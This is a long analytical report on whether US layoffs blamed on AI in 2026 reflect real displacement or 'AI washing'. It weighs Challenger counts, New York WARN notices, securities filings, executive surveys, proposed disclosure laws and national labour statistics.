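After three quiet months, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total. The most cited reason was market and economic conditions, with 25,107 cuts, or 33%. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) takes these figures from the firm's full November report, and International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the same AI numbers. The figures also agree with the firm's earlier reports, since the year's 142,393 AI cuts and the 71,825 recorded from 2023 to 2025 add up to the November report's running total of 214,218.

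Andy Challenger thought the important change was "who is citing it". He said insurers and consumer products makers were tying AI and automation to long-term plans. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012. It lists 5,711 in insurance, a record slightly above the previous peak in November 2008.

The change may come down to two companies. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030 would remove up to 15,600 jobs. Ohio, the company's home state, had 15,790 announced cuts in November, against 1,380 a year earlier, so the firm probably recorded a number near the top of that range. Human Resources Director reports that Procter & Gamble named AI among its reasons, although its head of product supply had spoken to investors of automation. If the firm put the whole plan under AI,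 it supplied about three quarters of the month's AI cuts:

15,600 ÷ 20,992 = 74%

That leaves about 5,400 for every other employer, slightly less than the total for insurance, where Allstate cited AI as a factor.

If the 15,600 cuts were spread evenly over the four years to 2030, they would come to 325 a month. Counting 325 instead of the full plan would have put November's AI total at about 5,700, lower than January's. The jump therefore mostly reflects what one manufacturer expects to do by the end of the decade, and very little of it can be displacement that had already happened.

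Consumer products companies had also been cutting jobs before they began to cite AI. CME Group (2026) lists 10,057 cuts in the industry in August, led by Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. The companies must have given another reason for at least 2,600 of those cuts, since employers in all industries attributed only 7,423 cuts to AI in August and September combined.

The spread across industries weakens one common explanation for AI-attributed layoffs, that companies overhired from 2020 to 2022. Overhiring was mostly a problem of technology companies, and it is a less obvious reason for a detergent maker to want fewer people in its factories in 2030. Insurance may be the more informative of the two industries because much of its work is reading documents and answering customers, which current AI can do. An insurer that cuts those jobs now will soon find out whether it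 can handle the same number of claims without them.

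## What employers say when the law requires an answer

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons employers choose to give for layoffs, and employers usually risk little more than embarrassment if those reasons are wrong. They risk more when they describe a layoff to a state government or tell shareholders how they use AI, so a company that falsely blames AI in a press release should be more reluctant to repeat the claim to either one. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI or automation was a cause of their mass layoffs. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies gave notice of mass layoffs, and none said it was.

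### New York's checkbox

A WARN notice is the advance notice of a mass layoff that larger US employers must give under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* explains that the federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site. New York's version covers employers with at least 50 workers and layoffs of as few as 25 people. It requires 90 days' notice, according to the lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025).

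In January 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect data on layoffs linked to AI. Since March of that year, employers filling in the state's layoff notice form have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and name the technology.

HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported in February that none of the 160 or so companies had ticked the box. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gave the same result on 18 May, again for "more than 160" companies, so it may add little to the February count. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated the finding in December, but she also described the first year. The finding is therefore weak evidence about March to July 2026, when AI was the top reason employers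 gave for job cuts nationally.

Even so, a result of none out of 160 is informative. If 2% of employers would have ticked the box, the chance that none of 160 did so is:

0.98¹⁶⁰ = 0.04

The true rate was therefore probably below 2%. It isn't directly comparable with the 4.5% of announced US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, because the 4.5% is a share of jobs, and a few large companies can account for most of those jobs. Employers also attributed only 75 cuts to AI in the first half of 2025, so hardly any were blaming it publicly in the first months of the new form.

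HR Grapevine points out that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices without ticking the box, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools. But a company can use AI without believing that AI caused its layoffs. Amazon is an even weaker example of a contradiction, because it had hardly blamed AI for either of its two large rounds of cuts. Leaving the box empty was consistent with its public statements. Layoff Tracker, a website that republishes state records, lists Amazon notices that match the dates of those rounds, one from 28 October 2025 for 45 New York employees and another from 27 January 2026 for 44. Exposing AI washing would require finding an employer that blamed AI for a layoff but left the box empty when it reported the same layoff.

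### A narrow question with a safe answer

National Law Review says the result could mean that AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or that it was and employers were not reporting it. A third possibility is that some employers sincerely blamed AI in public and also answered the state truthfully, because the form covers fewer cases than the phrase "because of AI" does.

According to Gutstein and Uddin, the follow-up question is which technologies the employer has implemented. An employer whose AI already does the laid-off workers' jobs should clearly tick the box. An employer that cut jobs in anticipation of AI, to pay for AI, or because it lost customers to AI could tell a reporter that AI was the reason and still have a reasonable argument for leaving the box empty.

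The form is also unclear. National Law Review notes that New York never amended the WARN statute itself, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer (Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory). The state also hasn't defined "technological innovation or automation" or said whether AI must be the only reason for a layoff or can be one of several. The law firm Littler warned at the start that Hochul's proposal gave no guidance on how to present the information.

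An employer in doubt has good reasons to leave the box empty. Ticking it leads to another question and possibly to a bad headline. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells services to HR departments, as telling Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Naming AI in a press release may please investors, but naming it on the form brings no such benefit. Because public statements are biased towards naming AI and notices are biased against it, a notice alone can't show that a press release is wrong.

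WARN notices also miss some displacement altogether. The 12 nursing jobs that Montefiore cut fall below the state's threshold of 25. An employer that stops filling vacancies, as Salesforce says it did in customer support, doesn't need to give notice either. According to the Washington State Legislature, the federal rules don't apply to a layoff of 50 to 499 people who make up less than a third of a site's workforce, so a company could dismiss 400 people from an office of 2,000 without a federal notice.

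These weaknesses explain why many employers would leave the box empty. But if AI had been replacing people in a large share of New York's mass layoffs, at least a few employers with an obvious case would probably have ticked it. That none did is fairly good evidence that such replacement was rare in large layoffs there up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence that companies blaming AI in public were making it up.

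### What companies may tell investors

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, which can include the reason for a large layoff. Suppose a company says that AI now does the work of 1,000 former employees. Investors will expect the company to sell as much as before at a lower cost. If it cut the jobs because orders were falling, investors will pay too much for its shares. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warned that companies "can face serious repercussions" if regulators think they have misled shareholders about the reason for layoffs (Bracewell (2026)).

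The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied the same principle when it charged two investment advisers over their claims to use AI, but those cases were about the services the advisers sold. A false reason for a layoff would usually be harder to prove, because a regulator can check whether an adviser has the software it advertises, but not what an employer would have done without AI. A regulator or a court can demand internal emails and staffing plans, though, and the case would be much easier to prove if those showed that the board had settled on 1,000 cuts before anyone mentioned AI.

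The law also gives predictions more protection than statements about the present. A chief executive who predicts that AI will make a smaller team possible takes less legal risk than one who says a particular system has already replaced 1,000 people. So the threat of a lawsuit discourages the most specific false claims much more than vague ones.

Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, disclosed in its June 2026 annual report to the SEC that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. It separately wrote that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). This is better evidence of displacement than a remark on a podcast, because Oracle could face legal trouble if AI had not reduced its workforce at all. But Oracle did not say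 how many of the 21,000 job reductions were due to AI, and its statement would be true whether the number was 500 or 20,000.

### AI in company filings, 2017 to 2025

Oracle's sentence is one of thousands about AI in the filings of large US companies. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) measured how many of these sentences describe AI that a company actually uses. He did a keyword search of about 33,000 annual, quarterly and other reports by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 share index at any time from 2017 to 2025. The search found 26,279 passages about AI, each made up of a sentence and the sentences around it.

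A small language model then labeled each passage operational, planned, pilot, general or uncertain. To count as operational, a passage had to identify the company or one of its units, an AI technology and its purpose, and state explicitly that the company was using the technology or had finished introducing it. A statement that the company uses machine learning to route customer requests would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not. The model classified each passage three times, and at least two runs had to agree and cite overlapping text.

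Karasan checked the results against 1,000 passages that a human annotator had reviewed, partly with AI assistance. The model had missed almost half of the operational passages, so he used the reviewed sample to correct the totals.

| Per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |
| Passages about AI in use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
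| Share about AI in use | 25.8% | 13.5% | |

Companies were therefore reporting much more use of AI, but they were writing about AI in other ways even more often. Most of the other material was general or too unclear to classify. The share about plans hardly changed, which is a little surprising given how many executives were telling reporters what AI would soon do. The general material may include warnings to shareholders about the risks of AI, which don't report any use of it, so it isn't necessarily hype.

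The yearly figures better support the idea that real effects were coming. Passages about AI in use stayed at about 9 per 100 filings in 2022 and 2023, then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, as one would expect if companies talked about AI first and introduced it a year or two later. But several passages can describe the same system, and Karasan did not verify that any of the systems worked. He also did not measure jobs. A company that uses AI to route customer requests may have replaced its receptionists, or it may have kept them and shortened its queues.

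Filings probably still deserve more trust than promotional material. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026), a study of exaggerated claims about technology by Chinese companies, describes firms that use cautious language in their annual reports while making bolder claims in videos and on social media. If American companies do the same, the growth in reported use is unlikely to be just advertising.

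### Making employers report AI-related job losses

Several governments now want more information than New York's checkbox provides. Giella describes new laws in Connecticut and California and a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. New York's legislature passed an AI Labor Information Act that same month, and legislators there have proposed two other measures.

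| Measure | What employers report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October |
| California, SB 951 | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed in September, takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs and hours lost or gained, and vacancies left unfilled, because of AI | Passed in June, governor has until the end of the year |
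| New York, S8928 | Percentage of positions affected, and the technology | Went to committee in January |
| New York, automation displacement protection act | Tasks to be automated, and the supplier of the system | Introduced this year |
| US Congress, Warner–Hawley bill | AI-related layoffs by companies and federal agencies | Introduced, not law |

The New York act would measure the most. It would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and every publicly traded company that does business in the state, with the first reports due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). Because it includes vacancies that employers leave unfilled, it could reveal displacement without layoffs. In late August the sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor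 Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), and Giella's 3 December survey of state rules does not include it. In November Hochul vetoed another AI bill, which would have made AI systems warn users about possible errors, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026).

Employers would have to estimate the jobs lost "in full or in part" to AI. Honest companies could read that phrase differently, and the state would add their answers together even though they measured different things. The firm in the earlier worked example cut 1,000 jobs and would have cut 700 of them without AI. It could report 1,000 if AI played some part in its thinking about every job, 300 if it subtracted the cuts it would have made anyway, or 100 if it counted only the people whose work AI was already doing.

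Critics quoted by National Law Review make a similar objection. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says that most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them, so it is often unclear whether AI contributed to a job cut. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, expects the reports to be inaccurate, unhelpful or both, and suggests that New York work with AI companies to get more timely information. Those companies' usage records would be harder to embellish than an employer's estimate, but they would not show why anybody lost a job.

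A duty to report would also change what employers gain from each answer. Under the proposed displacement protection act, workers who lost their jobs to automation would get a 90-day transition, with continued pay or retraining. Employers that admitted to automation would have to pay for that transition, so few would claim it falsely, but many would be tempted to deny it when it was true. Michelle Hinchey, the senator behind the AI Labor Information Act, originally wanted to tax companies that replaced workers with AI. She dropped the tax because she couldn't say clearly enough where the money would go. The tax would also have damaged her data by making it expensive for employers to admit that they had replaced workers with AI.

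Reporting is more likely to reduce AI washing if outsiders can see each company's answer. Under the AI Labor Information Act, the state would publish totals by industry, region and size of business, so a company could boast about AI to investors and report almost nothing to the state without the public noticing. The fine is only for failing to file a report, and its maximum of $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, is trivial for a large company.

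WARN notices are better suited to catching a contradiction, because each one covers a particular layoff and is usually public. Once California's law takes effect, a reporter will be able to compare a company's press release with its notice. Some companies may then stop blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others may give a reason in both that is as vague as the one Commonwealth Bank gave for its September cuts, which would avoid a contradiction without explaining the layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves the penalties unchanged, so California is relying mainly on the extra disclosure to make employers more careful.

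## What executives and managers tell researchers

A company has less reason to exaggerate or hide AI's role in its layoffs when its answer won't be published under its name. Several groups of researchers have surveyed executives on those terms. In the largest survey, which ended in January 2026, about nine in ten executives said AI had not changed the number of people they employed. The two least reliable surveys asked about motives, and they suggested that many companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI, or emphasize AI because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

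### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Sydney asked their own panels of companies the same questions. Executives estimated how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business" over the past three years. They chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

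Answering that question comes close to estimating what would have happened without AI, because a well-informed executive should subtract any cuts the company would have made anyway. Companies don't have to subtract those cuts in a press release or a WARN notice.

| Country | Executives reporting no effect so far | Average effect on jobs, past three years | Average effect expected, next three years |
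|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.19% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | −1.36% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | −0.06% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.05% |
| All four | More than 90% | 0.00% | −0.68% |

The researchers calculated the averages by counting every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, so the results are only approximate, despite the decimals. The difference between past and expected effects is still clear. Only 63% of executives expected no effect over the next three years, while 18% expected AI to reduce their workforce slightly and 8% expected a cut of more than 5%. British executives had also become more pessimistic since early 2025, when they expected a fall of only 0.8%.

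Much of the expected reduction would not appear in a layoff announcement. The Bank of England asked some of the British companies that expected AI to shrink their workforce how they would do it. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

These panels are unusually trustworthy. The US and UK organisers recruit executives by telephone, confirm their jobs and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues also found that the companies' reported employment growth has followed national figures for about ten years, and that their forecasts of their own employment are informative. But those checks cover only total employment, and there is no official count of jobs lost to AI to compare with the executives' estimates of its effect.

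A 2026 survey of private companies worldwide by S&P Global, a financial data firm, found a slightly more negative effect. The share of companies reporting that AI had eliminated jobs in the past 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had added jobs. Most companies could still have seen no change.

### The finance chiefs' 44%

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives, most of them chief financial officers. (The press reported on a March version, which gave the number as nearly 750.) Co-author John Graham of Duke University directs the survey panel, which Duke runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. According to the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026), 602 of about 2,500 panel members answered in November and December 2025. Another 132 executives,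 recruited through business groups and Duke's alumni, answered by mid-January. The median company had 118 employees.

Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of the finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts, and this claim spread widely. But the executives had answered an open question about the roles or responsibilities of employees who "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". Half wrote that AI would replace none, 6% were unsure, and 44% named some. An answer could refer to the past or to an unspecified future date. It could also refer to only part of a job, so the 44% could include a company that hands data entry to AI and keeps the clerk.

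The same executives' numerical answers confirm that few of them expected large cuts. Companies that named a replaced role expected AI to lower their employment by an average of 0.55% in 2026, or about one job in 180, while those that named none expected AI to raise it by 0.22%.

### How 734 answers became 502,000 jobs

The other widely quoted figure from this survey is a projected loss of about 502,000 US jobs in 2026. It comes from a separate question, in which executives estimated how their company's use of AI would change its total employment over the next 12 months. They chose from seven ranges, and Baslandze and colleagues replaced each range with a single number, so a fall of "1 to 5%" became 3%. For a company with 1,000 employees, that means a loss of 30 jobs, although the executive may have expected to lose 10 or 50.

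The researchers then weighted the answers. Companies of a size or industry that was too rare in the sample counted for more, as did companies with more employees. Finally, they applied the average change in each of four broad sectors to the number of people who work there. The losses in manufacturing and construction, low-skill services, high-skill services and finance add up to:

57,665 + 61,638 + 271,290 + 111,243 = 501,836

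That is less than 0.4% of the workforce, and Graham told Fortune it was "not the doomsday job scenario" of some headlines. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000. It accounts for chance variation in who answered, but not for the possibility that executives are bad at predicting what AI will do. The total also depends heavily on about 160 large companies, which expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% on average, while small companies expected a tiny increase.

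The 502,000 is a net change in headcount, so layoffs and unfilled vacancies count equally, and jobs that AI creates at other companies in the sample offset both. Fortune described it as a ninefold rise from the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, but that total includes only announced cuts and doesn't subtract new jobs. The survey's own figure for 2025 is a better baseline. Both large and small companies put AI's effect on their employment that year at an average of −0.01%, so the finance chiefs were predicting that a negligible effect would grow but remain small.

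The 12 months they were forecasting had almost ended by early December 2026. Employers had by then attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI since January, or 28% of the projected loss. This doesn't show that the projection was more than three times too high, because most of the loss may have come from hiring fewer people. If American companies divided their reductions as the British ones expected to, only a third would come from people leaving:

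501,836 ÷ 3 = 167,279

That is close to the number of announced cuts, though partly by coincidence. The number of people leaving includes those who resign or retire, while the announced cuts include Procter & Gamble's plans up to 2030 and any cuts that companies falsely blamed on AI. The comparison shows only that the projection and the count could both be roughly right.

The four-country survey supports the size of the projection. US executives in the survey expected AI to reduce employment by 1.19% over three years, or roughly 500,000 jobs a year in a workforce of about 125 million. The agreement is reassuring, but the Atlanta Fed helps run both US panels, and the executives in both may have been influenced by the same news coverage.

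There is also some reason to expect a smaller loss. In its 2026 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey found that companies' AI-related reductions over the past year had fallen well short of what respondents predicted in 2025. Yet more respondents than in 2025 expected reductions in the year ahead. Altman's forecast that the effect will soon be palpable matches what executives believe, but they also expected the reductions too early in 2025.

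### Productivity that executives see before it reaches sales

Baslandze and colleagues measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. Asked directly, executives said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also calculated the gain implied by the same executives' other answers:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

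This gave only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected 3.0% when asked directly, while their other answers implied 1.8%. Both the direct and implied figures come from executives' estimates, not company accounts, although people often describe the difference as a gap between perceived and measured productivity.

The researchers think the gap mostly reflects delay. Staff may already work faster while still learning to use the tools, and the extra sales come later. The direct answers for 2025 match the implied gains for 2026, which fits this explanation. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match may only mean that executives expected their impressions to come true. The researchers list optimism among the weaknesses of survey data.

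Because of this gap, a company that acts on its impressions will cut more jobs than its results justify. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants to keep its output the same. It would need 18 fewer people if productivity rose 1.8%, but only six fewer if it rose 0.6%. If it cuts 18 jobs when its sales reflect only the smaller gain, 12 of those layoffs are anticipatory, even if the finance chief believes that AI is already doing the work.

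Among companies that had invested in AI, those that rated reducing labour costs as a very important motive expected employment growth about one percentage point lower in 2026 than the others did. AI may have made those cuts possible, or the companies may have wanted a smaller payroll before they bought any AI, in which case some of the cuts would have happened without it.

### Cuts in anticipation of AI

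The best-known evidence on anticipatory layoffs comes from Tom Davenport, a business professor, and Laks Srinivasan, who reported their survey in Harvard Business Review in early 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, describes the sample as 1,006 top executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. The newsletter Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the main results:

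| What the company had done | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large headcount reductions in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large reductions because of AI actually in use | 2% |

The Return on AI Institute published the study with Scaled Agile, a company that trains businesses in new ways of working. The headline of their press release, Scaled Agile's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value*, compares the 60% who had made any anticipatory reduction with the 2% who had made large reductions because of AI in use. That comparison is unfair, because it includes small cuts on one side only. Comparing large cuts with large cuts gives:

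21 ÷ 2 = 10.5

The ten-to-one ratio still suggests that companies make large cuts much more often in anticipation of AI than because it has already replaced workers. This is consistent with Forrester's finding that nine in ten companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature system to do the work. But Scaled Agile sells training, and it has something to gain from the result. According to the same release, companies that measure the value of AI and train their leaders do better than others.

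The 60% figure is much too high for companies in general. In the four-country survey, only 26% of executives expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next three years, and a company that doesn't expect this has no reason to cut jobs in anticipation of it. Adding everyone who reported any effect so far would bring the share to about 36% at most. The share could be higher only if many executives left anticipatory cuts out of both answers, perhaps because they didn't count AI they had not yet adopted as having had an effect.

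The implied losses are also implausibly large. If 21% of US employers of all sizes had cut a tenth of their staff, the country would have lost about 2.6 million jobs, more than twice the total cuts employers announced in 2025 for any reason. Davenport and Srinivasan probably reached bigger companies that were more interested in AI. The 60% may also include milder measures than layoffs, since Bacudo describes these companies as having "reduced or frozen hiring".

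Surveys of large companies routinely give higher figures. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives told the consulting firm Mercer they expected AI and automation to cause at least some headcount reduction within two years. Leaving a single vacancy unfilled would count as a reduction. Angelo (2026) describes a survey in which the research firm Gartner asked 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue about job cuts, and 80% reported workforce reductions. Many had cut jobs regardless of how far they had adopted AI, and the companies that cut jobs did not earn a better return on AI. Large companies cut jobs often, so many will cut jobs and buy AI in the same year whether or not one caused the other.

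### "Plays better with stakeholders"

Resume.org, a careers website, asked about AI washing more directly in a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, according to People Managing People, a management website. Of those surveyed, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. People Matters reports that 55% of the companies intended to reduce their headcount in 2026, although 92% also planned to hire.

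The survey's wording weakens this apparent admission by most American managers. The phrase they agreed with must have come from the questionnaire, since hundreds of people would not have thought of it independently, and agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than volunteering one. Hiring managers also don't usually decide what a company tells investors. Emphasising AI isn't necessarily AI washing under the strict definition either, because a company with a tight budget and a useful chatbot may prefer to talk about the chatbot without inventing its role.

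The people answering may not all have been hiring managers either. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys aimed at a particular group attract impostors, who claim whatever job qualifies them for the payment. They cite a 2017 study by Chandler and Paolacci in which impostors made up as much as 80% of participants. If Resume.org used a paid panel, as such surveys often do, even a moderate number could distort the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the respondents were impostors and that 80% of those agreed with the statement, compared with 45% of real managers:

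0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 45% = 59%

The survey would then report a majority when most real managers had disagreed.

The survey's 59% figure doesn't fit well with public announcements. Employers gave AI as the reason for only 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025, and that share should have been far higher if most companies stressed AI whenever they laid people off. Some may do so only in meetings with staff or clients, which a count of announcements would miss. The survey is reasonable evidence that some managers knowingly use AI as the more attractive explanation, which is all Altman claimed in February, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

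### Why most executives report no effect while AI-attributed cuts rise

The confidential surveys and the public announcements conflict less than they seem to. Yotzov and colleagues' US executives put AI's effect on employment over three years at −0.09%. Applied to about 125 million jobs, that is:

125,000,000 × 0.09% = 112,500 jobs

Employers publicly attributed about 72,000 US job cuts to AI from 2023 to 2025. The estimate of 112,500 is rough, but it shows that nine in ten executives could truthfully report no effect even if the companies of the remaining tenth made all of those cuts. The steepest rise in cuts attributed to AI began in March 2026, after the surveys closed. The researchers plan to repeat their questions twice a year, so later rounds should show whether executives' private answers have changed as much as companies' public announcements.

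A few large companies can also cut many jobs without changing the typical answer. Suppose 99 companies employ 50 people each and one employs 5,050. If the large company cuts a tenth of its staff because of AI, 99% of the companies will report no effect, even though about 5% of all jobs are gone. The US, UK and German figures already give more weight to companies with more employees, which limits how much of the four-country result this can explain. But the US panel receives only about 1,000 responses a month, so it can easily miss the few very large companies that dominate the layoff announcements.

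The difference is also partly because the public count includes cuts that companies plan to make years from now, which an executive describing the past three years would leave out. The survey questions also cover only the company's own use of AI. Chegg, which lost customers to other companies' chatbots, could publicly blame AI for its layoffs and truthfully answer that adopting AI had not reduced its staff.

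Some of the difference may be AI washing, with executives blaming AI in public and admitting in confidence that it changed nothing. The surveys can't show how much, because the researchers report totals and nobody has compared what a company says publicly with what it tells researchers. Yotzov and colleagues have already matched the British companies in their survey to the companies' published accounts, so they could in principle match them to layoff announcements too.

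Even that would catch only executives who know that their public explanation is false. Those who have persuaded themselves would tell researchers the same thing they tell the public, and many are poorly placed to judge. The executives in the four countries averaged only 1.5 hours a week using AI themselves, and 28% did not use it at all. About 3,000 US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their companies by about 0.5% over the next three years, while US executives expected AI to reduce it by 1.2%. Unless the two groups work at very different companies, at least one of them is wrong about whether employment will rise or fall.

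## What national labour statistics show

Executives can choose what they tell the press, a regulator or a researcher about AI. National statistics mostly avoid that problem because they measure how many people have jobs, how many want one and how much the economy produces, whatever reasons employers give. They don't track those reasons, so they can't show that a particular company blamed AI falsely. They can show whether AI is already displacing workers in large numbers, and there was almost no sign of that in the US workforce as a whole by late 2026. However, employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best.

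### How researchers score AI exposure

No official statistic records whether a worker lost a job to AI. Researchers instead compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. If AI is displacing workers, employment should weaken most in the most exposed occupations.

Several of the studies below use a score devised by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, which starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if that would require extra software built around the model. The occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three count in full, four count as half and three don't count:

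(3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5

A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that AI could replace half the people in that job, because the score is the same whether saving time on a task makes a worker redundant or more useful. The jobs with high scores are also a strange mixture. When two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas divided US jobs into three groups by exposure, the most exposed group included secretaries, customer service representatives and the supervisors of shop staff, while cashiers were in the least exposed group.

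Anthropic publishes an alternative based on actual use. It sorts requests to its Claude models by task and by whether the user hands the work over to the AI or does it with the AI. This comes closer to showing whether AI replaces workers or assists them, but it only covers Anthropic's customers.

### The workforce as a whole

The Yale Budget Lab looks for displacement by tracking the occupational mix (the share of workers in each kind of job) and how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed. If AI were replacing office staff on a large scale, the mix should change unusually fast and those people should take longer to find work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* that the mix had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption, and that spells of unemployment had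 not lengthened. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Unemployment rates support the same conclusion. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides workers into five groups by their exposure to AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. The whole labour market has weakened a little, and exposed workers have done no worse than anyone else. In a Census Bureau survey cited in the review, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

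It is tempting to conclude that employers who blame AI must be making it up, and the headline of Rogelberg's article does link the Yale result to AI washing. But the layoffs in dispute are too few to affect these figures. Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, by the Challenger, Gray & Christmas count, and the US labour force is about 170 million:

142,393 ÷ 170,000,000 = 0.084%

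Even if AI caused every one of those cuts, all of them took place at once and nobody found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the government publishes the rate only to the nearest tenth. The rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 100,000 people. At most about 84 of them would have lost their jobs in these layoffs, among the many who change jobs or stop work for other reasons. The mix of occupations would also barely change.

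So the Yale result can't show whether employers who blame AI for layoffs are telling the truth, but it does rule out much larger effects. Rogelberg cites a prediction by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could displace 6% to 7% of the US workforce if companies adopt it widely. The lower figure would be about 10 million people, or about 70 times the number of AI-attributed cuts, and a change of that size should show up in both of the lab's measures. Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, expects the next big test to come in a recession, when employers would have more reason to adopt AI quickly.

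### Output per worker

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, proposed a different test in January 2026. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the remaining workers would each produce more, so productivity growth should be speeding up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, reports the firm's finding that productivity growth had recently slowed. In its own summary, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), the firm accepts that some vulnerable sectors may already be losing jobs but doubts that AI will raise unemployment much over the next few years.

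A few weeks later, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson drew the opposite conclusion. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing. More output from fewer workers than expected means higher productivity, which he estimated rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling the increase a trend (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

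Official figures now allow a comparison. They cover output per hour in US businesses outside farming.

| Period | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, annual average | | 2.0% |
| 2024, annual average | | 3.0% |
| 2025, annual average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The annual figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CME Group, and the first estimates for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), an item on a flooring trade site, relays the revisions.

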